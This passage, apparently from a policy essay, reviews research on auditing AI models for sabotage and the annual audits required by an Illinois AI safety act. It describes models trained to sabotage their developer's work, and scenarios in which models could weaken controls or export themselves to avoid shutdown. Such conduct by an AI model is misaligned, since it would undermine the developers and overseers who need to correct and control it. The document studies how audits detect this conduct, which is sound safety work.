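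In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind trial at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from some 700 starting instructions, and a researcher had two hours to judge the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts were almost always right, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The harmless models also behaved oddly at times, and the researcher gave each some chance, below 50%, of being a saboteur. Two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because an auditor that wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter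 of the time. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide, so the trial shows only that the audit can catch obvious cases.

Audits that find no misbehaviour need as much interpretation as those that do. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer used Petri to test its own model and several others in 16 invented scenarios, each of which gave the model a chance to weaken a control unnecessarily. In one scenario, some of the other models never considered exporting themselves because they hadn't noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their work. Their clean results are weak evidence of what they would have done if they had noticed. A good proposal should therefore state how the tester will recognise such runs, and should treat them as inconclusive.

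The scenarios may also be unrealistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue real sessions with coding agents, so the auditor has less to invent. In tests of three recent coding models, the continuations mostly stayed as realistic as the original sessions. A sponsor could give proposers a set of real sessions and reward them for finding the points where a test would be most informative.

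Public test sets lose their value as a basis for payment because proposers can tune their tests to them. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and evaluated its investigator on the same game. A sponsor that pays by measured error rates needs to measure them on flawed and sound models that no proposer has seen.

### The audits that Illinois will require

From 1 January 2028, large AI developers will need an independent audit every year under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. The Act has several rules on payment and independence:

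- The developer hires the auditor and may pay for the work.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make the payment, or its amount, depend on the results.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The report must disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest and how they were managed.

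The ban on result-based pay prohibits bounties from the developer and payments for belief movement or entropy reduction. But the developer still chooses its auditor, which caused the problems in Gujarat and in the laboratory. Even an auditor with no shares in the developer would want to be hired again the next year. The audit provision doesn't require random assignment, a central fund or repeat checks, and unlike the Gujarat rules, it doesn't limit how many consecutive years a developer can use the same auditor.

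Outsiders may find it hard to check the audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Auditors may also be hard to find. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist.

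The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety provisions, including its own published safety framework, rather than whether its models have flaws, so proposals would mostly test the organisation. For example, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. A proposer could suggest drawing 20 of these decisions at random from a long list and checking that a dated review came before each one. If the developer had skipped the review one time in ten, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one omission. Most false alarms would come from lost paperwork, which the auditor could investigate before reporting a violation.

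The Act lets the auditor choose such tests, within generally accepted standards, and requires the report to describe the method. Its payment rules cover only what the developer pays the auditor, so a foundation or public agency could pay people and AI systems for proposals according to their rated value, and publish the best ones before the first audits begin. Auditors would be free to ignore the proposals, but readers could tell from the method described in each report whether they had.
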